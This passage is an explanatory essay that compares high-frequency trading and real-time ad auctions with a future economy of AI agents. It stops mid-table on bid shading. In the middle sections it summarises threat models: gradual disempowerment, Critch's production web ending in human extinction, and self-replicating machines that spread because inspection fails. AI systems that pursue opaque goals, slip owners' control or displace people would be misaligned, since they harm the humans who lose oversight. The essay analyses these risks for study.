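# Algorithmic trading and real-time ad bidding as earlier machine-run markets

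## Markets in which no person approves each deal

Algorithmic trading uses programs to buy and sell securities, such as company shares. The programs choose the timing, price or size of each order. Programmatic advertising uses software to buy and sell advertising space. In its best-known form, real-time bidding (RTB), an auction held while a web page loads determines which ad appears on it. In both markets, programs deal with other programs, and no person looks at a deal before it goes through.

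When a reader opens a news site with an empty advertising slot, the site sells one showing of an ad in that slot, called an impression, through an online marketplace called an ad exchange. Google, which runs a large exchange, tells buyers that their bidding programs receive a message about the impression. Each program analyses the message, selects one of its advertiser clients and replies with a price and the ad, or with an empty bid if it is not buying. In the simplest case, described in Google's *Real-time Bidding* guide for programmers, the highest bid wins and the winner's ad fills the slot. The whole process takes around 100 milliseconds. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* gives bidding programs a deadline of between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and the type of auction, and allows them to miss it on at most 2% of requests. Google's system automatically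 sends fewer requests to programs that are often late.

A share trade can be over much sooner. On the London Stock Exchange, a market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share and earns the difference between the two prices. If the price of a closely related asset jumps, the market maker's selling price may suddenly be too low. Several firms' programs then send orders to buy at that price while the market maker's program tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first one it processes succeeds and the rest fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, reconstructed such races from nine weeks of the exchange's 2015 message records, which include failed attempts as well as trades. There were 537 races a day, about one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, an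 index of the hundred largest British stocks. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Exchanges have since become faster. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), the equipment at Eurex, the company's derivatives exchange, makes 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) the shortest possible measured reaction to new market data for any firm. On the most active products, about ten firms react in under 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of that minimum.

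People react far more slowly than this. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. That is more than twice as long as a typical ad auction and more than 20,000 times as long as the London winning margins. Google's longest deadline, one second, would give a person time to press the button but hardly enough to work out what the impression was worth. Yet Aquilina and colleagues point out that people on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of financial transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s.

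*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on economies of AI agents, cites high-frequency trading (HFT) as an existing economy that moves faster than people can react. HFT is algorithmic trading that depends on very fast reactions and holds positions only briefly. The paper treats trading programs as far simpler than the agents it has in mind, and suggests that those agents may bring "high-frequency negotiation" as a counterpart. How well the older markets indicate what an economy of AI agents would be like depends largely on which decisions the machines in them make.

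### Three levels of decision

A *transaction-level* decision is whether to make this one trade or bid, and at what price. A *strategy-level* decision is which rules, models and settings will make the transaction-level decisions. A *mandate-level* decision is what the activity is for, how much money it may use, and whether it continues at all. These labels are a device for the present comparison and not terms of art in finance or advertising. A shoe company that advertises online and a firm that trades London shares would face decisions like these:

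| Level | Online advertising | Share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Whether to bid for this reader's impression, and how much | Whether to send an order to buy at the market maker's old price |
| Strategy | Which readers count as likely customers, and how often one person may see the same ad | Which price movements elsewhere count as a signal, and how large a movement triggers an order |
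| Mandate | Whether to advertise online at all, and with what budget | Whether to trade London shares at all, and with how much of the owners' capital |

Programs make the transaction-level decisions in both columns, but both people and programs can set strategy. Google lists defined bids and frequency caps (limits on repeat showings) among its tools for buyers, and a person can set these by hand. A program that revises its own bidding rule based on past results also sets part of the strategy, so the boundary between the two levels is not always clear.

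Automating deals therefore differs from automating the choice to be in the market. The shoe company's marketing director approves none of the company's individual bids, but decided that it would bid and can cut the budget to zero tomorrow. The trading firm's owners are in the same position.

A right to stop is worth less the more its holder loses by using it. A trading firm that insisted on human approval of every order would lose every race it entered. Its owners could leave the business, but the races would continue just as fast without them. Each owner can keep full control of a mandate without having much control over the kind of market they all trade in. Changing the market requires a rule that binds all the firms in it.

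### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, without a sudden takeover or AI systems conspiring to seize power. It is the most developed account of how people might lose control of an economy in this way.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large societal systems currently serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems partly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate its citizens and keep their cooperation. An economy that needs workers has to pay them, and workers spend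 their pay on what they want. People therefore drive most of the demand and provide much of the supply. According to the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite for the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, wages would no longer be households' main source of income, and consumers with less to spend would have less say over what companies produce. Strikes would lose their force because employers would have another source of labour. A firm that kept close human oversight of its decisions would fall behind firms that handed them to AI, so the shift could happen even if few people in business wanted it. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI would collect those rewards more efficiently. Trouble in one system would also spread to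 the others, since companies can use economic power to gain political influence and protect the arrangement.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of this shift. In the milder, relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, even rich, while they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous on paper.

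The argument applies only if AI displaces most human labour and thought, and it relies heavily on the claim that dependence on people has mattered more than voting or shopping. That claim is hard to test because, according to the paper, nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

Trading plays only a small part in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. They mention it alongside product recommendation and logistics as a field where people have already delegated "some small amount of choices" to algorithms, and they list financial markets too fast for human participation as a feature of the harsher future they describe. The fastest individual trades already happen too quickly for people to take part. But the mechanism they describe works through labour and income, and a market can be far too fast for any person while the money in it still belongs to people and serves purposes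 they chose.

### The production web

Competition between firms is one of several pressures in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It drives all the events in the "production web", an earlier scenario that AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the main version of the story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that do not automate their decision-making fall behind. The most automated firms respond faster, can handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. They begin to form a small economy by trading with one another, at first in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. After robotic manufacturers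 join, the group can eventually operate without any input from outside companies.

Human-run banks are now too slow for these firms, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered harm. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The story ends in human extinction, as industry uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

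Critch then retells the story in different ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time, because the pressure to produce more and faster does not depend on who carries out which step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. If the diagnosis is right, the remedy has to include less competitive pressure or better ways for competitors to cooperate, because fixing or shutting down one company's software would not be enough. A faster variant, the "flash economy", begins with free software for bargaining in natural language. Programs built on it browse the web for profitable business relationships, arrange them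 by email and take a cut. Within 60 days there are dozens of these programs.

The story is weakest at the mandate level. If each company's software served its owners faithfully, they could spend the profits on whatever they liked, and a web of very efficient companies would simply be a rich economy. The story therefore has to explain how the owners lose control. In Critch's version, the companies' true objectives are opaque and result from training on what worked commercially in the early days, so the software may not be working for the owners at all. Boards could also lose control of perfectly obedient software by giving up one check after another, because checking takes time and their rivals have stopped doing it. This second route seems more relevant to existing markets, where the race for speed has already removed people from individual trades. For Critch's scenario to happen, the same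 pressure would have to remove people from decisions about strategy and then about the mandate.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) with a similar outcome. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines tend to more than replace themselves. If nobody can perfectly distinguish the mutants from sound machines, they spread in every stable equilibrium until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. Because the result depends on imperfect detection, it is as much a reason for concern about inspection as about automation.

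### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a text, and then usually train further to give answers that people rate highly. A language-model agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as browsers, accounts and payments. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, which accompanies a survey of 30 such products by Leon Staufer and colleagues, characterises agents by four features: they operate with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals through planning and subgoals, act directly on the world through tools, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. Its examples include ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean only that no human is in the loop, without implying that the system has a will of its own. An ad-bidding program also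 acts on the world without a human in the loop, but it does one job. Hadfield and Koh give the contrasting example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user sets the budget and purpose, and the agent works out what to sell, whom to deal with and on what terms. Hadfield and Koh add that modern training methods routinely leave an agent's goals opaque, so its users cannot be sure what it is optimising.

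### Three views of the older markets

One view is that stock exchanges and ad auctions are the first stage of gradual disempowerment, where people began to hand over economic decisions that they may not get back. A second view is that these markets show people can delegate millions of transactions to machines and still control what the machines are for. A third is that programs that only place orders and bids are too narrow to be a precedent, worrying or reassuring, for language-model agents.

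## How automated trading works and how large it is

### The order book

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, an electronic list of offers to trade that nobody has yet accepted. Each entry is a limit order, which gives a number of shares and the worst price its sender will take. Suppose the book for an imaginary share looks like this:

| Side | Price | Orders, earliest first |
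|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.02 | Cedar, 500 shares |
| Sell | $50.01 | Ash, 300 shares; Birch, 200 shares |
| Buy | $50.00 | Dale, 400 shares; Elm, 300 shares |
| Buy | $49.99 | Fir, 600 shares |

The gap between the best selling price and the best buying price is the spread, here one cent. Under the usual rule, price-time priority, orders at the best price trade first, and the earliest goes first among orders at the same price. A new order to buy 400 shares at up to $50.01 therefore takes all 300 of Ash's shares and only 100 of Birch's. In the book above, an order to buy 700 shares at up to $50.02 would get 500 shares at $50.01 and the other 200 from Cedar at $50.02. With a limit of $50.01, the order for the last 200 shares would go unfilled and join the book as the new best offer to buy.

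An order passes through several machines on its way to the book. The investor's broker checks it against the client's limits, and software called a router picks a trading venue. At the exchange, a gateway checks the message and passes it to the matching engine, the computer that keeps the book. The engine compares each order with the other side of the book, then fills it, fills part of it or adds it to the book. The exchange sends a confirmation to both parties and publishes the change to its data subscribers. Other firms' programs read the update and may send new orders in response. In the United States, the shares and the money change hands on the next business day.

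### Market making and the value of speed

A market maker keeps both buy and sell orders open. Suppose a firm offers to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00 and to sell 1,000 at $50.01. If one investor sells it 1,000 shares and another buys 1,000 from it, the firm pays $50,000 and receives $50,010. It earns $10 before fees without needing an opinion about the company. The firm makes its money by doing this many thousands of times a day.

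A one-cent spread is tight for a $50 share. Virtu (2026), itself a large market maker, put the spread of the median S&P 500 share at 7.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in March 2026, excluding the first and last half-hour of the trading day. That would be about four cents on a $50 share.

The firm can lose money if the price moves between the two halves of the pair. Suppose a jump in the wider market raises the share's value to $50.06. The firm's offer to sell at $50.01 is now out of date, or stale. Its program sends a cancellation, but a faster trader's order to buy reaches the matching engine first. The firm sells 1,000 shares for five cents less than each is worth and loses $50, the profit on five matched pairs.

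Over a day with 30 matched pairs and ten such jumps, a firm earns $300 from the pairs. If it never cancels its quotes in time, it loses $500 on the jumps and ends the day down $200. If it cancels in time on half of the jumps, it loses $250 and ends the day up $50. The difference is due only to speed, since the firm quotes the same prices and values the share correctly in both cases.

The slower firm could protect itself by setting its buy and sell quotes two cents apart. Thirty pairs would then earn $600, enough to cover its losses from the lost races. But incoming orders go first to rivals who quote a cent apart, so the firm would probably not complete 30 pairs. A market maker that drops out of the race loses business, whatever the race costs investors as a whole.

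Time priority rewards speed as well. When the price moves up a cent, the first firm to post an order at the new price goes to the front of the queue and gets the next trade. Market makers therefore replace their orders constantly. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) studied 100 shares during May 2013 and found that specialist HFT firms changed or cancelled 40% of their orders within 0.2 seconds. Investment banks took up to five seconds to reach the same proportion.

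At these speeds, distance from the exchange matters. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a machine one kilometre farther away receives news five microseconds later, and its reply takes five microseconds longer to arrive. Winning margins in the London races were 5 to 10 microseconds, so an extra kilometre would often have been enough to lose. Firms therefore rent space for their machines in the same data centre as the matching engine, a practice called co-location. According to the *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, EU law lists co-location among the identifying features of high-frequency trading and requires exchanges to offer it on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

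### Four kinds of trading program

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch market regulator AFM, distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out a purchase or sale that someone else has decided on, from trading algorithms, which make the investment decision themselves. The second group includes algorithms for market making, arbitrage and systematic investing.

**Execution algorithms** exist because large orders move prices. If a pension fund sent a single order for 500,000 shares, it would use up the sellers at the best price and then pay more and more to those further up the book. An execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over hours or days. A popular target is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). If trade *i* in a day's trading is for *qᵢ* shares at price *pᵢ*, then

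VWAP = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* / Σ *qᵢ*

To stay close to this average, the program buys in proportion to the market's usual activity. If a tenth of a normal day's volume trades in the first half-hour, the program tries to buy 50,000 of the 500,000 shares then. In a 2025 survey of hedge funds by the trade magazine *The Trade*, about 63% of respondents used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded, and 74% used VWAP programs (Cocksedge, 2026, *Beyond the Data*). Splitting orders this way adds to the number of small trades. *Retail Trading Insights* (2025), from the US exchange operator MEMX, reports that odd lots, typically trades of fewer than 100 shares, made up 66% of all US share trades in August 2025, up from 57% in January 2023. Higher share prices also contributed to that rise.

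**Arbitrage** programs look for two prices that should match but don't. If someone is selling a share at $50.01 on one exchange and someone else is buying it at $50.03 on another, a program that buys 1,000 shares on the first and sells them on the second earns $20 before fees. Programs can also trade on gaps between the price of an index fund and the prices of the shares it holds. Price gaps open constantly because the same share trades on so many venues. The *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, lists 17 American stock exchanges and more than 30 alternative trading systems, which match orders without being exchanges. Bouveret and colleagues suggest that fast traders may have helped competition between venues develop by tying the venues' prices together. Arbitrage programs also take much of the money that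 market makers lose on stale quotes, and the same firm often does both arbitrage and market making.

**Systematic funds** use models to choose investments, which they usually hold for days or months. Such a fund might score 3,000 companies every evening on profitability and recent price changes, then use an execution algorithm to buy shares in the top tenth. Microseconds matter little to these funds, but their programs choose which companies investors' money goes into, which a market maker's programs hardly do.

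High-frequency trading is, as the AFM points out, a technique rather than a fifth kind, and mainly market makers and arbitrageurs need it.

People keep different decisions in each case:

| Kind of program | What people typically decide about strategy | What people decide about the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Which algorithm to use, the deadline and the highest acceptable price | Which share to buy, how much of it and for whom |
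| Market making | Which shares to quote, how to value them and how large a holding to allow | How much of the owners' capital to risk, and whether to stay in the business |
| Arbitrage | Which prices should move together, and how big a gap justifies a trade | As for market making |
| Systematic fund | Which data and signals the model uses, and how much risk it may take | What the fund is for, and whether investors leave their money in it |

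Execution algorithms leave the most to people, since a person chooses which shares to trade and how many. At a market maker, nobody chooses to own a particular share at a given moment. Staff control the firm's holdings only indirectly, through models and limits they set beforehand.

### From trading floors to matching engines

SIFMA dates the first American stock exchange, in Philadelphia, to 1790. For most of the next two centuries, traders on exchange floors made deals by voice and hand signal. Nasdaq began to show dealers' prices on screens in 1971, but dealers still agreed trades by telephone. In London, brokers abandoned the exchange floor after the "Big Bang" reforms of 1986, and the exchange opened an electronic order book for the largest companies in 1997.

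Regulation did much to speed up the change in the United States, and SIFMA (2024) lists the main rules. The Order Handling Rules of 1997 made dealers display customer orders that improved on the dealers' own prices. Regulation ATS gave electronic trading systems a legal footing in 1998. Decimalization, which began in 2000, cut the minimum price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent. At the narrowest possible spread, a market maker buying and selling 1,000 shares now earned $10 instead of $62.50, a margin far better suited to machines handling huge numbers of trades than to people. Regulation NMS followed in 2005. It forbids an exchange to fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange, which in practice only computers can check continuously.

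The price steps are still under revision. Cboe, the third-largest US exchange group, reports in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had scheduled a second minimum step for shares priced above $1 to start in November 2026.

In March 2006 the New York Stock Exchange bought Archipelago, an electronic exchange. Archipelago's successor, NYSE Arca, handled 10.4% of US share volume in February 2026, compared with 8.7% for the original exchange, according to SIFMA's monthly figures. The Covid-19 pandemic closed the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor on 23 March 2020 (SIFMA, 2020), but trading continued electronically.

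Regulators wrote the rules for this market and the exchanges' owners bought the machines, so it was created by people rather than by trading programs. But once it existed, a firm that wanted to make markets in large companies' shares had little choice but to automate.

### How much trading there is

US stock trading averaged 17.6 billion shares a day, worth $1.1 trillion, in 2025, according to Cboe. Both figures were more than 40% higher than in 2024. The busiest day was 9 April, when President Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of his new tariffs and volume reached 31 billion shares. Virtu reports 20.5 billion shares a day for March 2026, above the 2025 average.

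Messages far outnumber trades. US regulators track orders for shares and options across all venues in a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or roughly 600 billion per trading day, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The plan the SEC approved in 2016 had allowed for about 14.6 trillion a year. Part of the growth came from quotes for options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price later. The median daily number of these quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

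Only about half of American share trading goes through the exchanges' order books. Off-exchange trading passed half of annual volume for the first time in 2025, at 50.6%, though Virtu's figure for March 2026 was lower, at 46.6%. In June 2025, according to MEMX, exchanges handled 48% of volume, alternative trading systems 11%, wholesalers 34% and other dealers 7%. Wholesalers are market-making firms that fill small investors' orders themselves. When someone presses "buy" in a broker's phone app, a wholesaler's program is often the seller, at the best public price or slightly better. A handful of firms dominate this business. The largest, Citadel Securities, traded more than 28.9 billion shares in September 2025, according to Global Trading's *HRT and SIG execution quality steady in busier September market*.

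Order books matter more in Europe. ESMA (2026) found that on-book trading made up a steady 75–80% of share volume between 2022 and 2025, although continuous trading in visible books lost market share to auctions and to dealers who trade with their own clients. Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) puts the value traded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at €64.7 billion a day in April 2026, 52% of it through continuous trading in visible order books.

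### How much of it is high-frequency

The best estimates come from Europe, where the regulator, ESMA, collected quarterly figures for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. HFT made up around 60% of share trading. ESMA used the definition in EU law, which requires fast infrastructure such as co-location, no human intervention in individual orders, and a high rate of messages. The minimum rate is an average of two messages a second in one security, or four a second across all securities on a venue. Two a second adds up to about 61,000 over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. No person could sustain that rate, but the fastest firms far exceed it, so the 60% includes many programs too slow to compete when microseconds matter.

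Bouveret and colleagues at ESMA had already shown how much estimates of HFT depend on the method. They used two methods to measure HFT in the same 100 shares from nine EU countries. One counted all activity by firms whose main business was HFT. The other counted a firm's trading in a share if the firm changed or cancelled its orders in that share quickly enough.

| HFT share, May 2013 | Counting specialist firms | Counting fast behaviour |
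|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Most of the difference comes from investment banks, which account for 22 of the 43 percentage points of value under the second method and none under the first. A bank may run a fast trading desk alongside a slower business for clients. The first method misses the fast desk, and the second probably counts some of the slow client orders as HFT. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound. ESMA's later figure of 60% is above both, but it uses a different definition and different data, so the difference is a poor measure of how much HFT grew in between.

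The figures in the table differ almost as much between rows as between columns. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, so their share of orders is much larger than their share of the money traded. Their share also depends on whether one counts trades or sides of trades. If fast traders made half of all purchases and half of all sales, and buyers and sellers were matched at random, they would account for half of the volume. But they would take part in three-quarters of all trades, because only a quarter (½ × ½) would have a slower trader on both sides.

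No recent public estimate of similar quality exists for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) noted that the term had no precise legal or regulatory definition. Many of the published numbers come from the industry. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* traces two of them, 61% of US share volume in 2009 and 51% a few years later, to the consultancy Tabb Group, and mentions a newspaper that gave 70% in the same week. The introduction to a UK government working paper, Atak (2011), in *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, put the American share near three-quarters and the British share above one-third, without a source for either. Cocksedge repeats a range of 60–73% for algorithmic trading in US shares and attributes it to JP Morgan, Bloomberg and a survey by the Bank for International Settlements,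 but that survey covers currencies and derivatives, not shares. Markets Media gives "close to 45%" for 2025, but for a wider group that includes all non-bank market makers.

Some articles also present old figures as current. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives the HFT share in Europe as 24% to 43% "now", the range that Bouveret and colleagues measured in May 2013.

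None of the American figures is reliable enough to quote as a measurement. They are consistent only in showing that the share is large, which the SEC had already concluded by 2010, when it called HFT "a dominant component of the current market structure". A proper count could probably be made from the audit trail's records.

Figures for *algorithmic* trading are higher but less informative, because the legal definition is broad. Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023) reports that about 75% of transactions on Dutch venues are algorithmic. Under EU law, a trade qualifies if a program sets any one feature of the order, such as its timing or size. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that the trade still qualifies when people intervene. A pension fund's purchase through a VWAP program therefore counts as algorithmic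 even though a person decided to make it, so the share of trades that programs decided to make may be lower than 75%.

Automation had also spread unevenly. ESMA found that bond trading on EU venues involved almost no algorithms until mid-2019. The share of bond trading done by algorithms other than HFT then jumped to about 80% within months, so abruptly that a change at a few venues, or in their reporting, may partly explain it. Around 70% of derivatives trading still involved no algorithms at the end of 2019.

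### Fixed rules and machine learning

In 2022 the AFM surveyed and interviewed a group of Dutch high-frequency firms and found that 80% to 100% of their programs for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. People often describe trading programs as rule-based, in contrast to modern AI, but by then that was only partly true. In options trading, the firms used machine learning more to estimate quantities such as volatility, the size of a price's typical swings, than to set prices directly.

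The AFM explains the change with a simple program that buys a share whenever it predicts a higher price one second from now. In the older version, experienced traders write the prediction rule, for example that a price which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising. The newer version replaces only this rule, using a statistical model that makes the prediction from 1,000 inputs, each weighted according to past data.

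The real models had hundreds or thousands of inputs. Most described the order book and recent prices, such as the balance between waiting buyers and sellers over the last few microseconds. The models did not analyse the companies whose shares they traded. Firms updated the weights regularly, so a program's behaviour could change without anyone rewriting a rule. But programmers had limited its possible actions to sending, changing or cancelling an order. The AFM found no use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action best serves a goal, though most of the firms thought it might become promising.

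Machine learning had thus taken over part of the strategy level, judging which signals matter and how much. People still chose what to predict, which inputs to try and what the program could do with the prediction, but they gave up some understanding of how the models worked. Most of the firms told the AFM that they were not much concerned about explaining their models, because the orders a program sends are what matter. The AFM replied that if a program seems to disrupt a market, someone has to be able to explain its behaviour to judge whether the trading was legitimate.

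The AFM warned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general and that the technology was changing quickly. Its later survey of 323 institutions, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The share was highest, at up to 75%, among large fund managers and proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The proprietary traders used AI to predict prices, as in 2022, and also to optimise their trading strategies.

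## How real-time ad bidding works and how large it is

An ad exchange holds a separate auction for every impression because the value of each depends on who is looking, at which page and when. Each buyer's program has to work out what each impression is worth. A stock exchange can keep a single list of offers for all of a company's ordinary shares because those shares are identical.

### From page load to ad

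Suppose a woman opens a news site on her phone, and the shoe company from the earlier example would like to reach her. IAB Tech Lab's *Programmatic Auction Definitions*, a guide from the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry trade body, breaks the process into steps. In simplified form, they are:

1. The page contacts the publisher's ad server, the program that decides what fills each slot. If the publisher's sales staff have already sold the slot to an advertiser, the ad server can show that ad and the process ends.
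2. Otherwise, the slot goes on offer through one or more selling platforms, which represent publishers. The industry calls them supply-side platforms, or SSPs.
3. The selling platform checks that it has the right to sell the slot. It may add its own data about the reader.
4. An ad exchange, which is often part of the selling platform, sends a bid request to buying platforms, which represent advertisers. These are known as demand-side platforms, or DSPs.
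5. Each buying platform compares the request with its clients' campaigns and replies with one or more bids, or with none.
6. The exchange throws out late and faulty bids, and bids from advertisers the publisher has blocked. It then picks a winner.
7. The ad server compares this winner with offers from other exchanges and with the publisher's own campaigns, and makes the final choice.
8. The phone displays the ad, and the companies involved record the sale.

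The winner at step 6 can still lose at step 7, and the final winner's ad may never appear if the reader has already left the page. The highest bid doesn't always win, because a publisher may favour campaigns that its own staff sold, keep two competing brands apart, or limit how often one person sees the same ad.

The messages in steps 4 and 5 usually follow OpenRTB, a standard that IAB Tech Lab maintains. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes Google's own standard, Authorized Buyers, as the other main specification, but Google's exchange also accepts OpenRTB. An OpenRTB request can include the deadline for the reply. Google's *OpenRTB Integration* gives the usual maximum as 1,500 milliseconds, which is 500 milliseconds above the limit in Google's testing guide.

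One company can fill several of these roles. *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025) lists Google products at all three stages: a selling platform, an exchange and a buying platform. That arrangement is at issue in the US government's antitrust case against Google's advertising business.

### The data in a bid request

A buyer must know something about the reader to value an impression. A bid request in Google's format has an ID number, a description of the slot, and sections for the website or app, the device and the user. It can also list the kinds of advertiser the publisher refuses.

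According to Geoghegan, who works for the privacy group EPIC, the data may include device identifiers, an internet address, a postal code, GPS location and browsing history. In an app, code the developer has installed collects this information from the phone and passes it to the exchange. Lit writes in *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape* that the request then goes to dozens and sometimes hundreds of companies at once, and that the location can be accurate to within a few metres.

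All of these companies receive the data, but only one gets to show an ad. Google's format has a field that indicates whether buyers may use the data to build user profiles, and even when it allows this, only the buyer that wins the impression may do so. But the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, reports that experts see few if any technical controls to stop losing bidders from keeping the data. In 2024 it brought a case against Mobilewalla, a data broker that took part in these auctions, alleging that the company had kept data from auctions it lost, although the exchanges prohibited this. According to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Mobilewalla kept each phone's advertising identifier, the time and, if the owner had location sharing on, the precise location.

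Exchanges can reduce the detail they send to bidders. Google sometimes removes the end of the reader's internet address, or all of it, and can replace the exact browser version with a general description. This protects the reader's privacy but makes the impression harder to value.

### Pricing an impression

The basic calculation is short. Suppose that one in 50 people who click on the shoe company's ad buys a pair, and that the company makes $50 on each pair. A click is then worth $1 on average. If the buying platform predicts a 0.2% chance that this reader will click, the impression is worth

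0.002 × $1 = $0.002

Prices in this market are per thousand impressions (CPM), so the value is $2 CPM. If the same woman had looked at running shoes the day before, the platform might predict a 1% chance of a click, and the impression would be worth $10 CPM. Most of the skill is in predicting clicks accurately. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, such as predicting 0.3% instead of 0.2%, overstates the impression's value by half.

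The advertiser also has a budget, so the program can't buy everything that is worth its price. *DRIVE* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, states the problem for a campaign with *N* opportunities. Let *vᵢ* be the value of impression *i*, *cᵢ* its cost, and *xᵢ* equal 1 if the program wins it and 0 if not. With a budget *B*, the program tries to

maximise Σ *vᵢxᵢ* while keeping Σ *cᵢxᵢ* ≤ *B*

The advertiser may also set other conditions, such as a maximum average cost per sale. Many programs calculate their bids by multiplying every impression's value by the same number, λ, which they adjust during the campaign. If the shoe company has $1,000 for the day and the program has spent $700 by noon, the program might lower λ from 1 to 0.8. It would then bid $1.60 CPM for an impression worth $2 CPM. The program gives up the impressions on which it would have gained least and has money left for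 better ones in the evening.

### From second-price to first-price auctions

For years, most exchanges used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $2.00, $1.40 and $1.10 CPM, the first bidder wins and pays $1.40.

Under this rule, and leaving budgets aside, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the impression is worth, whatever rivals bid. Suppose it is worth $2.00 to the shoe company. A bid of $2.50 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between $2.00 and $2.50, and then the company overpays. A bid of $1.20 would not lower the price when the company wins, because the runner-up's bid determines it, but it would lose auctions such as the one above, which the company could have won at a gain of 60 cents.

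In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid. Google moved to this format in 2019, and *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) also lists Amazon's publisher service, Magnite, Microsoft's Xandr, OpenX and PubMatic among the platforms that have switched.

Part of the reason was mistrust. A company that bid $2.00 and was billed $1.80 could not check whether anyone had really bid $1.80. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2025) cites this lack of transparency about final prices as a problem with second-price auctions.

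The other reason was header bidding, which *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) credits with making first-price auctions popular. Publishers used to offer a slot to one exchange after another until one paid enough, a method known as the waterfall. With header bidding, they ask several exchanges at once and compare the results. Second-price auctions work badly in this arrangement. Suppose exchange A receives bids of $5 and $2, while exchange B receives bids of $4 and $3. If both run second-price auctions, A offers the publisher $2 and B offers $3, so B wins even though the highest bidder was at A. If both run first-price auctions, they offer $5 and $4, and the highest bidder gets the slot.

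The new format made bidding much harder. A company that bids its full value in a first-price auction gains nothing when it wins, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what the others will do. This practice is called bid shading. If *v* is the value of the impression, *b* the bid and *W(b)* the chance that *b* wins, the program looks for the bid with the highest expected gain:

(*v* − *b*) × *W(b)*

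For an impression worth $2.00 CPM, the figures might look like this:

| Bid (CPM) | Predicted chance of winning | Gain if the bid wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 70% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.60 | 55% | $0.40 | $0.22 |
| $1.30 | 40% | $0.70 | $0.28 |
| $1.00 | 25% | $1.00 | $0.25 |

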